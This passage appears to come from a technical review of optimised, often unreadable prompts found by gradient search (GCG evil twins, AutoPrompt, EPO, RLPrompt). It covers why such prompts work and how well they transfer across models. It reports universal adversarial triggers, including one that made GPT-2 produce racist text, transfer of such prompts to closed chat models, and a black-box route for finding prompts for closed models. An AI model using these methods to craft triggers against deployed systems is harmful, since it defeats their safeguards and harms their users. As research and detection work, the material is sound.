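Prompts that make a model write a particular text have to carry more information. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 answers from the chat model Vicuna-7B to an ordinary prompt, then used GCG to find another prompt that made the same answers as probable as possible. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string that begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "of stars efect". Its KL divergence from the original prompt was 4.4. GPT-4's reconstruction of the prompt from the same answers, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", was a worse substitute, with a divergence of 16.3.

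Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied how such prompts work. They gave Pythia-1.4B Wikipedia passages averaging 39 tokens and recorded its continuations. They then searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations, and found 2,473.

Rakotonirina and colleagues first deleted tokens one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 60% of the prompts, by an average of 1.9 tokens. The removable tokens were more often digits, punctuation or code fragments than the other tokens. The researchers call them fillers, which probably remain because the search has to fill a fixed number of positions.

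The last token could almost never be removed, and it usually leads naturally into the continuation. One prompt is mostly nonsense but ends "until Lisa put", and the model continues with "the finishing touches on the cover." Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in the Pile, but pairs made of a prompt's last token and the continuation's first token are about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

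The remaining tokens act partly like keywords. In one prompt, replacing "Dad" with "meal" changed the continuation from "the need to protect his family" to "the need to protect his food". But the order of the tokens also matters. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all but the last token, the new continuations had an average BLEU score of only 0.05 (BLEU measures overlap with the original continuations, from 0 to 1).

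The original Wikipedia passages behaved similarly. More than 99% could lose tokens without any change to the continuation, and on average 57% of their tokens were unnecessary. The last token was again the most important, and shuffling the others again badly disrupted the continuation. This supports the view that unreadable prompts rely on the way models process all text. However, the passages were nearly four times as long as the prompts, so we would expect them to contain more unnecessary tokens. The result may also not apply to AutoPrompt's classification prompts, which are combined with a different input text each time and don't have to produce one exact continuation.

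### Reordering, deletion and new data

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) tested AutoPrompt on natural language inference, using RoBERTa-large and two datasets, CommitmentBank (CB) and MNLI. For each dataset, they ran four searches, each using 200 training examples to find ten trigger tokens. The prompts averaged 68.3% accuracy on CB but only 37.7% on MNLI, where guessing among the three classes would get about a third right. The MNLI results are therefore weak evidence about robustness, because accuracy could hardly fall further.

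On CB, shuffling the trigger tokens reduced accuracy to 54.2%. Deleting a single token reduced it to between 59.4% and 65.6%, depending on the token's position, and deleting seven at random reduced it to 54.8%. No single token was essential, unlike the last token in Pythia's prompts. One likely reason is that RoBERTa processes text in both directions and fills in a blank, so the end of the prompt has no special role.

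Ishibashi and colleagues compared these results with a hand-written prompt, whose score dropped only from 95.1% to 92.7% when they shuffled it. But they had also fine-tuned the model with that prompt, so the model had already learned the task and the wording hardly mattered. The comparison doesn't show that hand-written prompts are more robust on an unchanged model.

Prompts found on MNLI scored 42.9% on CB, far below the 68.3% scored by prompts found on CB itself. The MNLI prompts had barely worked on MNLI either, scoring 37.7%, so the gap is weak evidence of a failure to generalise. Prompts found on CB scored 36.1% on MNLI, close to the MNLI prompts' own score.

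In another test, annotators rewrote the hypotheses. When the rewrites kept the correct label the same, accuracy on the CB prompts' test pairs rose from 54.5% to 55.5%. When they reversed the label, accuracy fell to 42.3%, so the model often failed to follow a change in meaning.

### What happens inside the model

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) repeated the evil-twin search on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens to make its prompts easier to interpret.

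Melamed and colleagues removed each token in turn and measured the KL divergence between the shortened prompt and the full one. Usually one token mattered far more than the rest. In a prompt that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie" and ends "waved glanced dancers.", removing the final full stop gave a divergence of 16.2, while removing "Bee", the next most influential token, gave 2.8. Punctuation and nouns were generally the most influential tokens in both optimised and ordinary prompts. The main difference was that the optimised prompts used tokens that are rarer in the training data. The researchers suggest that models have learned less about these tokens, and that this may give the tokens a stronger signal during the search.

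Optimised and ordinary prompts also produce different activations in the model. A simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy from a few of the activations at the last token, but its accuracy was close to chance when both groups were ordinary prompts. A service could use such a classifier to detect optimised prompts.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a separate mechanism for gibberish. When Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero, the model's top ten predictions changed about as much for ordinary prompts as for optimised ones in most layers. They also converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. In chat-trained models, the probabilities for the two prompts in a pair started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged in the last few. In models without chat training, they differed more from the start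 but also converged at the end. The computations can differ because the search only requires both prompts to produce the same output.

### The price of readability

FluentPrompt makes prompts more readable by penalizing improbable text, and its average accuracy was slightly higher than that of projected descent alone. One five-token prompt it found, 'Kubrick, "The Shining', has a perplexity of 13 and scored 87.5% on film reviews. The best prompt found without the penalty scored 87.6% but had a perplexity above a million.

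These examples are better than average, though. For ten-token prompts on film reviews, the penalty and the added noise together reduced the typical perplexity from about 1.1 million to 10,600, and text at that level is still gibberish. Even the fluent prompts didn't state the task. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow instructions.

#### A curve instead of a single penalty

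The right strength for the penalty is hard to know in advance. Thompson and colleagues therefore search with several strengths at once, in a method called evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO). It extends GCG and maximises

f(z) − λ · (average −log p of each prompt token)

where f(z) measures the desired effect of the prompt z and λ is the strength of the penalty. EPO keeps eight prompts, one for each value of λ from 0.1 to 10. In each round, it uses the gradient to propose 32 single-token changes to every prompt, tests them all and picks the best one for each λ. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one of the prompts, because the search often gets stuck in local minima. The result is a range of prompts from fluent but weak to strong but unreadable.

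In one experiment, the goal was to make Pythia-12B predict a particular next word from a prompt that didn't contain it. The table shows the word's score minus the highest score of any other word, with the prompt's perplexity in brackets. A difference of 3 makes the word about 20 times as probable as that other word.

| Target word | Most fluent prompt | Intermediate prompt | Strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
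| dog | −1.58 (72) | 3.24 (208) | 4.62 (18,840) |
| AI | −6.66 (46) | 2.85 (128) | 4.54 (10,989) |
| grand | −2.25 (47) | 3.48 (115) | 4.87 (1,481) |

Prompts with a perplexity of 100 to 200 achieve most of the effect, and that perplexity is within the normal range for 12-token excerpts from the Pile. For "grand", the intermediate prompt was "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", which could easily continue with "grand opening". Above 200, large increases in perplexity bring only small gains.

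#### Where fluency costs more

The penalty did more harm when Cardoso and colleagues added it to GCG to search for prompts that activate a feature. Stronger penalties led to lower activations. Three raters judged how clearly the prompts revealed what the feature responds to, and a moderate penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer even without the penalty, so improving the search was more useful for this purpose than making the text more fluent.

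In the evil-twin experiments, the search without a fluency penalty came closer to the original prompt than the search with one in 70 of 100 cases. Limiting the search to common English tokens did not clearly worsen the results, so avoiding strange characters is evidently easier than producing fluent text.

RLPrompt lost the most performance when its prompts were made more fluent. Deng and colleagues limited which tokens the policy could choose when writing prompts for changing a review's sentiment. The average perplexity fell from 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving the review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4, below the 64.2 average for hand-written prompts. The combined scores for the task were also much lower. Low perplexity isn't enough to make a prompt understandable to people. One of the fluent prompts was "I love my life (", which is readable but contains nothing about rewriting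 a review.

### Triggers on models outside the search

Wallace and colleagues tested whether their universal triggers worked on models not used in the search. For sentence pairs, they searched with the averaged gradients of two models and kept a third for testing. The five best triggers lowered accuracy on entailment pairs by an average of 90 points on the third model and 89 points on the two used in the search. This transfer isn't surprising, since all three models were trained on SNLI and could pick up the same clues, such as the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

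Reading comprehension is a harder test because word associations explain much less of the triggers' effect there. Wallace and colleagues searched first with one model and then with the averaged gradients of two copies trained from different random starts. Each cell in the table gives the success rate of the one-model trigger and then that of the two-model trigger. The search didn't use the models in the last three columns.

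| Question | Search model | QANet | ELMo-based | Character-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% → 31.6% | 14.2% → 14.2% | 49.7% → 49.7% | 20.6% → 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% → 34.4% | 21.9% → 28.9% | 4.2% → 7.3% | 15.4% → 33.5% |
| When | 44.0% → 39.4% | 20.8% → 25.1% | 31.4% → 24.8% | 18.0% → 18.4% |
| Where | 46.7% → 42.9% | 9.4% → 14.4% | 5.9% → 30.7% | 9.4% → 8.4% |

For "why" questions, both searches found the same trigger. For the other three types, averaging raised seven of the nine success rates on new models and lowered two. It also weakened the triggers on the original model, which suggests that some of their strength there came from quirks of that model.

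Wallace and colleagues also improved transfer by deleting tokens from the triggers and checking the effect on the ELMo-based model, which requires only black-box access to that model. The success rate rose from 49.7% to 72.9% for "why" questions and from 30.7% to 51.3% for "where" questions. Some of the deleted tokens had evidently been useful only on the original model.

The racist text trigger also worked on a larger GPT-2. It produced explicitly racist text in 63% of samples from the 117-million-parameter model and 58% of samples from the 345-million-parameter model.

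### From small models to large ones

Deng and colleagues tried RLPrompt's two-token prompts for film reviews on models of different sizes. The table shows part of their results, averaged over five runs. (The caption in their paper swaps the two axes, but the axis labels and the text support this reading.)

| Prompt found on | Accuracy on that model | On RoBERTa-large | On GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
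| DistilRoBERTa | 78.5% | 77.2% | 59.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 88.2% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.7% | 90.7% | 78.8% |
| distilGPT-2 | 72.2% | 82.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 80.5% | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 82.1% | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88.1% | 87.8% | 88.1% |

Many prompts did better on a larger model than on the one they came from, but this may only mean that the larger model is better at the task. Comparing them with prompts found on the larger model itself is more informative. On RoBERTa-large, prompts from GPT-2 Medium scored only 0.2 points below RoBERTa-large's own prompts, although GPT-2 is a different kind of model and the same prompts scored only 82.1% on GPT-2 Medium. Prompts from the smallest models transferred much less reliably. Prompts also transferred poorly from large models to small ones, with GPT-2 Large's prompts scoring only 65.5% on distilGPT-2.

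Melamed and colleagues found the opposite pattern with evil twins in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Prompts from large models worked very well on small ones, but prompts from small models transferred less well to large ones. A film-review prompt only has to make the right one of two words more probable, whereas an evil twin has to reproduce the probabilities of whole answers. The searches and prompt lengths also differed, so it's unclear which of these differences reverses the pattern.

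#### Closed models

Melamed and colleagues also gave 100 evil twins from Vicuna-7B to closed models and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original prompt. The share of responses with the top rating was 75% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4, 54% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku. The share for Vicuna-7B was 71%, so the prompts lost little or no effectiveness on some models.

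However, these searches started from GPT-4's readable guess at the prompt, and many of the results still contain key words from that guess. One includes "data model for a driver on a car", and another includes "aerate soil". A capable model could infer the request from those words alone. Showing that the unreadable tokens transfer would require testing the same prompts without them.

The closed models in this test also date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Even readable prompts can transfer unevenly between newer models. The instructions that Singhal and colleagues' policy generated for gpt-oss-20b in 2026 helped a larger model from the same family but slightly hurt three other models.

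### Can a small open model replace the gradients of a closed one?

A small open model can supply candidate prompts for a closed one, but only tests on the closed model can show which of them work there. The results for film reviews and SNLI suggest that this is most promising for classification with a few label tokens. A user could run several searches on open models, test the resulting prompts on the closed model with some labelled examples, and keep the best. Testing 50 prompts on 32 examples takes 1,600 requests, compared with about six million evaluations for an RLPrompt run. The user could then try deleting tokens, as Wallace and colleagues did.

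Averaging gradients over several open models may improve the candidates, but the models need the same vocabulary because otherwise their gradients score different lists of tokens. A closed model may also split the finished prompt into different tokens from those the search chose, especially if the prompt contains word fragments. Rakotonirina and colleagues summarise earlier work in which the prompts that transferred best contained more English words, and this difference in splitting might help explain that finding.

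Some searches cannot use a substitute model. Cardoso and colleagues point out that an internal feature belongs to one particular model, so a search for prompts that activate it needs that model's own gradients or activations. The Pythia results also give little reason to expect that a prompt found on a much smaller model will reproduce detailed behaviour in the target model.
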